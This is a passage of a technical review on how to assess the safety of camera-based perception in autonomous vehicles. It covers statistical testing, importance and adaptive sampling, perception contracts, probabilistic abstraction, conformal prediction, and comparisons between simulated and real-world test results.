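The first row is the zero-failure calculation, with miles in place of scenarios. The last row is for a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the vehicles' death rate were only 5 per cent lower than that of human drivers, showing this would take 215 billion miles.

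Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test driving before release. That still follows from these numbers, but it depends on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, 275 million miles would take about six and a half weeks and 11 billion about five years, but a fleet of that size would expose the public to the risk the test was meant to measure.

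The human benchmark also has to match the conditions the vehicle is designed for. Kalra and Paddock averaged over all roads and all weather because they were considering cars that can drive anywhere. A braking system designed for city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h should be compared with human drivers in those conditions. A count of deaths or crashes also includes those caused by planning failures, braking failures and other drivers, so it does not give a failure rate for perception.

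Developers can collect data faster by counting disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. Disengagements are more common than crashes, and California regulators publish reports of them. But their number may fall because the routes became easier or because the safety drivers waited longer before taking over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that extrapolating such a trend is unsuitable for supporting safety claims.

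### Importance sampling

Plain random sampling uses nearly all its runs on scenes in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling draws dangerous scenes more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this by giving each failed run the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the scene in real use and q(x) is the probability with which the sampler draws it. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs, including the runs that passed.

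Suppose the car fails in one region of the parameter space, which has a probability of 0.00001 in real use. A sampler visits the region in 20 per cent of its runs, in such a way that every failure has the same weight, 0.00001 / 0.2 = 0.00005. In 1,000 runs, the car should fail about 200 times, and the estimate is then 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000 = 0.00001. Chance makes the number of failures vary, with a relative error of

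√((1 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 1,000)) ≈ 6 per cent.

With plain sampling, the relative error after N runs is about √(1 / (0.00001 × N)), so the same precision takes about 25 million runs.

Now suppose that the car also fails when a pedestrian stands in front of a white van, and that this second region has a probability of 0.00003. The true failure rate is then 0.00004, but if the sampler never visits the second region, the program still reports 0.00001 with an error of 6 per cent. Running it longer reduces the reported error, but the estimate remains a quarter of the true rate.

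A common precaution is to draw some of the runs, say 10 per cent, from the operational distribution. Every region then has some chance of being visited, and the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the study. A single study can still be badly wrong. With 1,000 runs, the chance of visiting the second region is about 0.3 per cent. If a run lands there, its weight is about 10, which adds 0.01 to the estimate and makes it roughly 250 times too high.

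Falsification can help by finding regions the sampler should cover. But if the search never found the white van, a sampler built from its results will probably miss it too.

### Sampling perception errors

The ideal sampler would draw only scenes in which perception fails, in proportion to their probabilities in real use, but nobody could build it without already knowing which scenes those are. Adaptive methods approximate it in stages, using the worst runs from each stage to adjust the sampler for the next.

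Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this to a perception error model, a statistical model of a detector's mistakes. They ran the detector YOLOv3 on real street images from KITTI, and trained a small network to predict whether YOLOv3 would detect a vehicle. The network's input was 14 numbers describing the vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it was hidden. In the simulator CARLA, the test car followed another car at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind. When the car in front stopped, the test car had to brake without coming within 2 metres of it.

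The program learned how often to make the detector miss at each distance. It lowered the detection rate at distances where a miss could cause a crash and left it almost unchanged when the cars were far apart. It used ten stages of 100 runs each, then 100 more to make the estimate. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampler | Runs for the estimate | Runs that failed | Estimated failure probability | Standard error |
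|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Every detection has a 50% chance | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Every detection has a 50% chance | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second sampler produced more failures than the adaptive one but a much worse estimate. It made the detector miss at random, even where a miss had no effect, so nearly all of its crashes involved sequences of errors that are extraordinarily unlikely under the error model. With 100 runs, its estimate was more than 30 orders of magnitude below the adaptive one, although its standard error was only 18 per cent. A small standard error is therefore poor evidence that a sampler has found the failures that contribute most to the failure probability.

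The adaptive estimate, 5 in a quadrillion, is far too small to check against plain sampling. It is also not a credible crash rate for a real car. The error model determines errors separately for each image, so a long series of misses gets a tiny probability, but real misses often have a shared cause. If glare from a low sun hides the car in front throughout one encounter in 10,000, this alone gives a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, 20 billion times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the 14 numbers omit the weather, the time of day and reflections from the road, and that their model has no false detections.

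The study used real images to fit the error model but none in the crash simulations. It measured how a particular pattern of detection errors affects braking. To estimate how often the detector fails on images of new scenes, engineers would also have to sample those scenes.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into more common steps. In the braking example, suppose one run in ten brings the car within 9 metres of the pedestrian, one in ten of those brings it within 8, and so on for five steps, the last of which violates the 5-metre requirement. The failure probability is then 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. At each step, the program keeps the runs that got close enough and makes slightly altered copies of them. It accepts or rejects the changes so that the scenes keep their relative probabilities, then measures the share of copies that reach the next step.

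*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces these sharp thresholds with gradual ones. The method makes scenes with bad safety scores more likely in steps, and calculates the overall probability of failure by comparing each step's distribution of scenes with the next. It uses the gradient of the score, which indicates how to change a scene to make the score worse. A neural network also reshapes successive distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the comparison more accurate.

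The method needs a score that gets worse as a scene approaches failure. The car in the two-parameter search had its best score near the white van, so a program with a limited number of runs would probably discard those scenes at an early step and miss the failure.

Sinha and colleagues applied their method to several problems, including rocket design and two learned systems for autonomous navigation. The method tests perception if the simulator renders images and runs the network on them, because the estimate then includes the network's mistakes on those images. If the simulator passes on true positions instead, the estimate covers only the driving. In both cases, the method takes the operational distribution as given.

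### Sampling what other drivers do

Work on driving decisions has reduced the number of runs the most. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a program to drive the vehicles around a test car normally, except at selected moments when one makes a dangerous manoeuvre. They trained the program only on the few moments that could lead to a crash, because most moments in traffic cannot.

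On a simulated two-lane highway, they needed an average of 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. They also ran 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and obtained matching crash rates, a check that Innes and Ramamoorthy could not make. On two test tracks, they combined a real car with simulated traffic and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. They calculate that ordinary traffic would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track.

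Feng and colleagues varied the manoeuvres of other vehicles and the layout of the roads, but not the weather. Their crash rates therefore measure how well the car responds to other drivers, not how often its camera would miss a pedestrian.

### Using what was known before the test

The mileage calculations leave out everything engineers knew about a car before it started driving, which is unrealistic because a developer would normally have years of test results and design reviews. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with new data, but it usually requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which assessors can rarely justify.

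Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied a version of this method to road-test miles.

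Let a be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let b be the larger rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n independent scenarios without a failure, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most b is

a(1 − ε)ⁿ / [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The formula comes from a very conservative distribution, in which a car that meets its target has the highest failure rate the target allows, ε, and a car that misses it has a rate just above b. A rate just above b makes a long run of successes as likely as possible for a car that is not good enough.

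If ε is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 830 scenarios, compared with 3,000 in the calculation without prior knowledge. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent needs about 3,270. The two calculations define confidence differently, since the 95 per cent is now a degree of belief about this particular car, but the comparison shows how much the number of scenarios depends on the assessor's initial confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher who has worked on this approach to road testing writes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with such methods, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence before it.

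That starting confidence is hard to justify for a neural network. Engineers can point to earlier tests, experience with similar networks and the quality of the training data, but they have no proof that the network is correct. An assessor who uses the same test results to set the starting confidence and then to update it counts them twice.

The method can also give misleading results when the records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a classifier that can raise a false alarm or miss a hazard. Suppose it has made one error, a false alarm. A sceptic could have believed beforehand that a good classifier might occasionally miss a hazard but would never raise a false alarm. For this sceptic, the error proves that the classifier is not good, so the lowest possible confidence in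 it is zero. If the record shows only "one error", the sceptic can't draw that conclusion, and the calculated confidence is higher.

Assessors can avoid the zero if they can justify a minimum probability for each type of error. They also need records that distinguish the types, but if a car brakes and nothing happens, the recording does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe simulating what would have happened without the intervention, and note that the answer then depends on the simulation.

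### New software and new streets

Every retraining produces a different network, so failure-free miles with the old one are not direct evidence about the new one. A company that updates its software every month may never collect enough miles with any single version. Discarding all earlier evidence seems too strict for a small change, but counting it in full would assume that the update did no harm.

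Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to such cases. An assessor states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and this confidence limits how much the earlier miles count. Engineers can support the assessor's confidence by running both versions on the same recorded images and simulated scenes, but this comparison will rarely detect a difference in failures that happen once in 10 million scenarios.

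The failure rate can also change while the software stays the same, because roadworks, new kinds of vehicle and the seasons alter the operational distribution. If engineers have measured the failure rate θᵢ in each group of scenarios, they can recalculate the overall rate as the sum of θᵢ × Opᵢ, where Opᵢ is the group's new share of real use. For the taxi service, one term of the sum would be the 11.7 per cent failure rate in low sun multiplied by the share of low-sun scenarios in the new city.

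This works only if the scenes within each group stay the same. In winter, people may also wear darker coats. If the share of coats with a brightness between 30 and 50, where all the failures lie, increases from a fifth to a half, the failure rate in low sun rises from 11.7 to 29 per cent. Engineers who recorded only the height of the sun would not predict this increase. They can allow for some of the uncertainty by calculating the worst failure rate over a range of plausible distributions.

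*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* adapts the conservative method for moves to easier conditions, so that an assessor can take into account that the new environment is less stressful for the vehicle. The assessor also needs evidence that it is less stressful, because a quiet suburb may have less traffic than a city centre but more children who run into the road between parked cars.

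A more cautious approach is to release the vehicle in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a period of safe operation supports only a limited prediction, such as a low probability of failure over the next stretch of driving. If that stretch also passes without a failure, the prediction can extend further. The company still exposes people to some risk, but it limits the exposure while the evidence is weak.

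All these estimates can be wrong if the engineers left scenarios out of the operational distribution. If pedestrians pushing bicycles appear in 1 in 10,000 scenarios in real use but in none of the tests, even a billion successful tests could not support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 without separate evidence that the car detects these pedestrians.

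## Deriving guarantees that hold under stated assumptions

Proving that a vehicle with a camera is safe would require a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, which nobody has. Some researchers instead measure the perception component's errors on labelled data, then prove that the rest of the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors in use resemble the measured ones. This proof can be rigorous because the controller and the car's motion have known equations. The guarantee is only as strong as the evidence that the two sets of errors are similar.

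### Perception contracts

Suppose the car in the braking example travels at 15 metres per second and starts full braking at the first image in which the reported distance is 30 metres or less. Suppose also that the reported distance is never wrong by more than e metres. The car then starts braking no later than the first image it takes within 30 − e metres of the pedestrian. It moves half a metre between images, so it is still more than 29.5 − e metres away when it starts braking, and it stops more than 10.75 − e metres from her. If e is 5.75 or less, the car keeps the required 5 metres from her.

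This proof covers every sequence of errors within the bound, whether or not the errors are correlated. It also works for any network, because it depends on the network only through e. The engineer still needs data to show that the actual component satisfies the bound.

A perception contract extends this idea to bounds that vary with the situation. For each true state x of the vehicle, the contract M(x) is a set of estimates that the component may output. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) requires both conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the component's estimate lies in M(x) in every state and environment under consideration. Correctness means that the vehicle meets its requirement whichever estimates from M(x) it receives. In the braking example, M could allow an error of 20 metres when the pedestrian is 60 metres away, because the car would not brake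 at that distance in any case. At 24 metres, M must exclude an overestimate of 7 metres, which would delay braking until it was too late.

Li and colleagues build a contract in four steps:

1. Draw vehicle states and environments at random and run the perception component on each.
2. Fit a function that predicts the typical estimate for each state, and another for the radius around it that contains a chosen share of the samples.
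3. Compute a set that includes every position the vehicle could reach at each moment, given any estimates the contract allows. If this set stays within the requirement, the proof is complete.
4. If part of the set lies outside, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove environments with large errors, and repeat. If the whole set lies outside, report a counterexample.

Li and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and angle. The environments varied in ambient brightness and sun angle. The researchers wanted the contract to contain at least 90 per cent of estimates. To measure that share to within 1 percentage point at 99.9 per cent confidence, they needed about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000.

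After 12 rounds, the contract contained 92.4 per cent of the estimates, and the reachable set stayed within the requirement. The method had removed most of the dim conditions and a less obvious combination of normal daylight and sun glare that made the runway too bright for the network. The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 random landings under the remaining conditions, but violated it in 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions.

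The theorem, however, requires every estimate to lie in the contract, so 92.4 per cent is not enough. In the 30 successful landings, 410 of the 30,000 estimates lay outside it, an average of about 14 per landing. One aircraft left the set of positions reachable under the proof, so the proof did not apply to that landing, although the aircraft landed safely. A wider contract would contain more estimates, but the controller might not be safe for all of them. Treated as ordinary test results, the 30 successes support a failure rate below about 10 per cent per landing at 95 per cent confidence.

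A smaller weakness is that the sampling calculation assumes the contract was fixed before sampling, but Li and colleagues fitted the contract to the same samples. Engineers can avoid this by measuring conformance on fresh samples.

### Acting on the most dangerous possibility

A vehicle can't check a contract while driving, because M(x) depends on the true state, which the vehicle doesn't know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, reverse the contract. Their software works out which true states could have produced the component's estimate and gives the controller the most dangerous one. If the camera reports a car 35 metres ahead and the true distance could be from 27 to 40 metres, the controller acts as if the car were 27 metres away.

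They tested this in CARLA with larger networks than most work of this kind uses, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lane markings. The test car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a car in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. When given the true positions, the car was safe in all of them. When it relied on the networks, it crashed or left its lane in every scenario with one of the five kinds of bad weather, 45 in all. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the average driving time by only 2.8 per cent.

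Miao and colleagues learned the sets of possible states from 5,000 simulated examples, and the sets contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of the test data. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where the true state lay outside the set. But the outcome also depended on the controller. With the same networks, roads and weather, the correction prevented failure in all 15 bad-weather scenarios for one controller, 12 for another and 6 for the third. Some controllers may tolerate a wrong set better, or keep the car where the camera has a clearer view.

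All the images in this experiment were simulated, as in the landing tests. Separating perception from control is also a limitation because, as *VISION-SLS* (2026) points out, it rules out movements made to gain information. One such movement is a car creeping forward to see past a parked van.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

A contract is little help if the component sometimes misses a pedestrian completely, because the worst case is then that it misses her in every image. Probabilistic abstraction uses the frequency of errors instead of their limits. It starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts the component's answers for each true situation. For example:

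| True situation | Reports a pedestrian | Reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 950 | 50 |
| No pedestrian | 20 | 980 |

Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities, including a 5 per cent probability that the component misses a pedestrian in an image. Suppose the car is unsafe if it misses her in three successive images. An engineer can model this as a Markov chain whose state is the number of misses in a row. Each new image increases the count by one with a probability of 5 per cent and otherwise resets it to zero. The probability of missing her in three given images is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent.

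That multiplication assumes that the misses are independent, and the matrix does not show whether they are. The 50 misses could come from 50 unrelated scenes, or they could all come from the one scene in twenty in which a low sun hides the pedestrian throughout. In the second case, the probability of three misses in a row is 5 per cent, 400 times the result of the multiplication, although the matrix is the same.

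Without assumptions about correlation, an engineer can conclude from the matrix only that the probability is between 0 and 5 per cent. To narrow this range, engineers need labelled sequences, like those used to fit perception error models. Mitra and colleagues report that many verification methods treat each image separately, and they leave models that include time to future work.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied probabilistic abstraction to TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. This is the matrix for the heading:

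| True heading | Reports straight | Reports left | Reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its heading correctly in 67.5 per cent of images and as left in 30.4 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with the matrix for position, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's motion. PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in Markov chains, then calculated how likely the aircraft was to leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second because it no longer depended on the size of the network or the camera's resolution.

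The published probabilities are enough to work out a short run by hand. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, there is about a 1.7 per cent chance that it has turned too far after three steering decisions, and about a 0.9 per cent chance that it has left the taxiway. Engineers can use these figures to compare designs, but not as failure rates for Boeing's aircraft, because the model includes only a few positions and headings.

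Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a comparison by adding a guard, a set of rules that uses values inside the network to reject images it will probably misjudge. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the images, and accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent.

If the rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But successive images show nearly the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so whatever caused the first rejection will often cause the next nine too. Without the independence assumption, the probability could be as high as 17.9 per cent. The guard probably makes the aircraft safer, but the model's estimate of how often the aircraft will stop and wait for help is likely to be too low.

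### When the light changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images in use come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much this assumption can matter by giving separate TaxiNet matrices for bright and dark conditions. For one of the four combinations of position and heading in the published extract, the network gave the right answer in 475 of 562 bright images (85 per cent) and 125 of 1,094 dark ones (11 per cent), counting only answers within the extract. A single matrix for both conditions would understate the network's accuracy in bright conditions and greatly overstate it in dark ones. It would also omit a source of correlation, because an aircraft that taxis in the dark does so for the whole run.

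*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in new conditions. Peper, Miao and colleagues replace each transition probability with an interval that allows for sampling error, and compute the highest failure probability for any values in those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate how likely the new probabilities are to lie within the old intervals. The result has two parts, for example "we are 90 per cent confident that the model applies here, and if it does, the vehicle is safe in at least 99 per cent of runs".

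If conditions have changed a lot, the first number falls, and the engineer can tell not to rely on the second. However, the method needs new data with ground truth for each new environment. Peper and colleagues also tested it only on an artificial route-following task and a toy problem in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Another approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera with a learned image generator. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) did this for a small taxiing network in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't distinguish from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other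 variation, such as which part of a centreline dash is in view. It outputs a greyscale runway image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size the taxiing network takes as input.

Connecting the two networks gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which existing verification tools can handle. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any image from the generator could cause. From these, they calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

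The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof allows the two extra numbers to change arbitrarily from one image to the next, so it doesn't assume that errors are independent.

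However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, as with the verification competition's problems that include an image generator. The training set consisted of 10,000 simulated images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

To estimate how much the generator leaves out, they calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This can reveal a bad generator, such as one they trained that left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But a good result on the training images doesn't show that the generator covers new ones, and even a small difference in pixels could change the network's output.

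Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification attempt, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. This removed 36 per cent of the combinations. Excluding images that no camera would record is reasonable, but people had to judge the images by eye, because no formula separates a flawed runway image from an unusual one.

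Newer methods derive the images from geometry. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) computes bounds on how an image changes as the vehicle moves. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a camera could record over a continuous range of positions, in scenes of up to 750,000 Gaussians, the soft ellipsoids used in neural reconstruction. This could make proofs more applicable to real streets, although a proof would cover only the reconstructed scene.

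### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces an error bound without a model of the camera or the network. Suppose an engineer draws 99 scenes at random from the conditions of use, takes one image of each, and measures the error in the reported distance. She takes the 95th smallest error, say 4.1 metres, as the bound. For a new scene drawn in the same way, the error will be at most 4.1 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

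The argument relies on exchangeability, meaning that the 99 old scenes and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95 per cent probability. For n scenes and a permitted error probability α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 scenes the engineer might have drawn. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about 2 percentage points.

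A proof about a vehicle's motion usually needs the bound to hold in every image of a run. If the bound has a 5 per cent chance of failing in each image, it could be certain to fail at least once in a run of 60. To guarantee 95 per cent for the whole run without assuming independence, the engineer can allow each image a failure probability of 0.05 / 60, or 1 in 1,200. This requires at least 1,199 scenes and gives a much wider bound. She can instead treat each run as one example and record its largest error, so that correlation within the run no longer matters. But if she changes the controller, the car will take different paths and record different images, and the old runs may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones.

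Mitra and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used conformal prediction to design a controller for a simulated racing car with noisy lidar. The method guaranteed safety with a probability of 75 per cent, which is far too low for a car on a public road.

A change in operating conditions can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose the taxi service has a low sun in 6 per cent of its scenarios, and all the errors above the bound, 5 per cent of the total, occur in those scenarios. The bound then fails in five out of six low-sun scenarios, but the engineer could not tell this from the original 95 per cent figure. For the winter service, where the sun is low in 60 per cent of scenarios, the same bound holds only half the time.

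### Why the labels still come from people or simulators

None of these methods defines which images show a pedestrian. Mitra and colleagues explain that a perception contract refers to the true state of the scene, so it is not a specification of the network's inputs and outputs. An engineer can check the contract on an image only if a person, an instrument or a simulator has supplied that state.

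The other methods depend on the same information. A confusion matrix sorts images by existing labels, and conformal prediction measures errors against those labels. An image generator produces each image from a given position, which serves as the label, but the proof does not establish whether a person would recognise that position in the image.

Mistakes in the labels therefore carry over into the proof. If the people who labelled the images didn't count a woman pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, a network that doesn't detect her is counted as correct in the confusion matrix, which lowers the calculated probability of failure.

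## Checking simulated results against real cameras and vehicles

Most of the searches, repairs and proofs described so far used simulated images, so their results apply to a real vehicle only as far as the simulation matches reality. Researchers call the difference between a simulated result and the corresponding real one the reality gap. Testers can measure it by comparing simulated and real images, the perception component's errors on each, or the verdicts of whole tests run in simulation and in reality.

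### Images, errors and verdicts

Suppose testers run the braking example on a real street and in a digital copy of it. The car keeps its 5 metres as long as the network misses the pedestrian in no more than 12 images. If the network misses her in 2 simulated images and 10 real ones, the simulation greatly underestimates its errors, but the car passes both tests. With 12 misses in simulation and 13 on the real street, the errors are almost the same, but the car passes only the simulated test.

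A network may make different errors on simulated and real images that look alike to people, because it may respond to details that people overlook. In their review of reality-gap studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images can leave a vehicle's behaviour unchanged, and that a small difference in timing can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time.

A network can have the same average score on real and simulated images but fail on different scenes. Suppose it processes 1,000 pairs of matching real and simulated images and misses the pedestrian in 50 images of each kind, so its recall is 95 per cent on both. If the misses occur in the same 50 pairs, the simulated misses predict the real ones perfectly. If they are unrelated, only two or three pairs will contain a miss in both images, and the simulated misses are useless for finding real ones. Testers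 therefore need to compare the results pair by pair.

Simulated and real tests can disagree in two ways. In a false alarm, the vehicle fails in simulation but not in reality, and engineers may spend weeks repairing a fault that exists only in the simulator. In false confidence, the vehicle passes in simulation but fails in reality, so the fault may remain in cars on the road. A simulator that often produces false alarms can still be useful for finding candidate failures if someone checks them, but one that often produces false confidence can't support a claim that the vehicle is safe.

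Few researchers check whether a simulated test and a real one give the same pass or fail result. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compare sensor data or perception results and 96 compare how the vehicle drives, but only eight report how often it passed or failed, or how often a driver had to take over. Most of the studies (179) propose a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but a method can improve on an older simulator and still leave too large a gap for a particular test.

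Engineers in industry also judge simulators by what they need them for. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Participants said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but not perception, because shadows, reflections and surface materials are hard to reproduce. One participant described a problem that better images would not solve: networks can behave differently after engineers convert and compress them to run on the car's computer, so a simulation that uses the original network doesn't test the software the car runs. Seven of the nine participants came from the researchers' existing contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

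### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, directly compared verdicts from a simulator and a test track in Concord, California. They ran the same scenario in both, using Baidu's Apollo software each time. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, stopped partway and then walked on. The simulator contained a digital copy of the track, built from lidar measurements and tens of thousands of photographs.

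A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far she walked before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian, and the car violated this requirement in 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated tests. Fremont and colleagues then chose seven cases for the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three marginal ones that were safe but close to unsafe cases in the parameter space, and two surrounded by safe cases. On the track, a dummy on a motorised platform took the pedestrian's place.

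| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
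| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Fremont and colleagues report that 62.5 per cent of the unsafe simulated cases were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 per cent of the safe ones were also safe there. These percentages count runs (5 of 8 and 14 of 15) rather than cases. If the runs were independent, the exact 95 per cent confidence intervals would be 24 to 91 per cent and 68 to 99.8 per cent. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because the 8 runs repeat only two cases and the 15 repeat only five.

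The simulation helped to find dangerous cases. If it had been irrelevant and the runs independent, a difference as large as 5 unsafe runs in 8 versus 1 in 15 would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Overall agreement is a less useful measure, because the simulation agreed with the track in 19 of the 23 runs, but a program that labelled every case safe would have agreed in 17.

The figure of 93.3 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly all the cases were safe in simulation. If 1 in 15 of those were really unsafe, the 1,294 tests would include about 85 dangerous cases that looked safe in simulation, compared with about 16 that were correctly identified. The true number of missed cases is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately included marginal cases, and the only instance of false confidence occurred in one of them. But they ran just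 five track tests of the two cases surrounded by safe ones, too few to show how common false confidence is in such cases.

The robustness value did not predict that failure. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases. On the track, it came within 1.94 metres of the dummy in one run. A tester who checked only the cases with the lowest simulated scores would have missed this failure.

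The study is also weaker evidence about perception than about driving in general. Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, so the experiment did not test whether simulated camera images produce realistic errors. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and only one to perception. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. Another run of the same case was unsafe because of planning, so two runs can have the same result for different reasons.

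To measure the gap between the car's real and simulated paths, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, worked out when and how the dummy had actually moved, and simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the paths by the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in both position and time. The distance was 5.1 to 10.9 between the track and the simulations, in combined units of metres and seconds, and 1.1 to 3.7 between repeated simulations of the same run, so variation in the simulator's results explains only part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

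These distances are too large for a safety guarantee to carry over from the simulation. If the real car can be 5 metres from its simulated position, guaranteeing 2.5 metres on the track would require a simulated distance of more than 7.5 metres, even with no difference in timing. None of the seven simulated cases came close to that.

Track tests take a lot of time and labor, which explains the small number of runs. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for around 25 runs. They had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, because the platform could not start automatically. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from the track equipment.

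### A small car that failed in different places

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving systems in a small robot car on indoor tracks, where repeated crashes cost little. One was an end-to-end network, trained on real images of the first room, that steered from camera images. The other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

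Each system drove in up to four set-ups. In the fully simulated tests, both the car and the images were artificial. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved on a real floor, but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. The remaining tests were entirely real. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

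| Test | Real | Simulated | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
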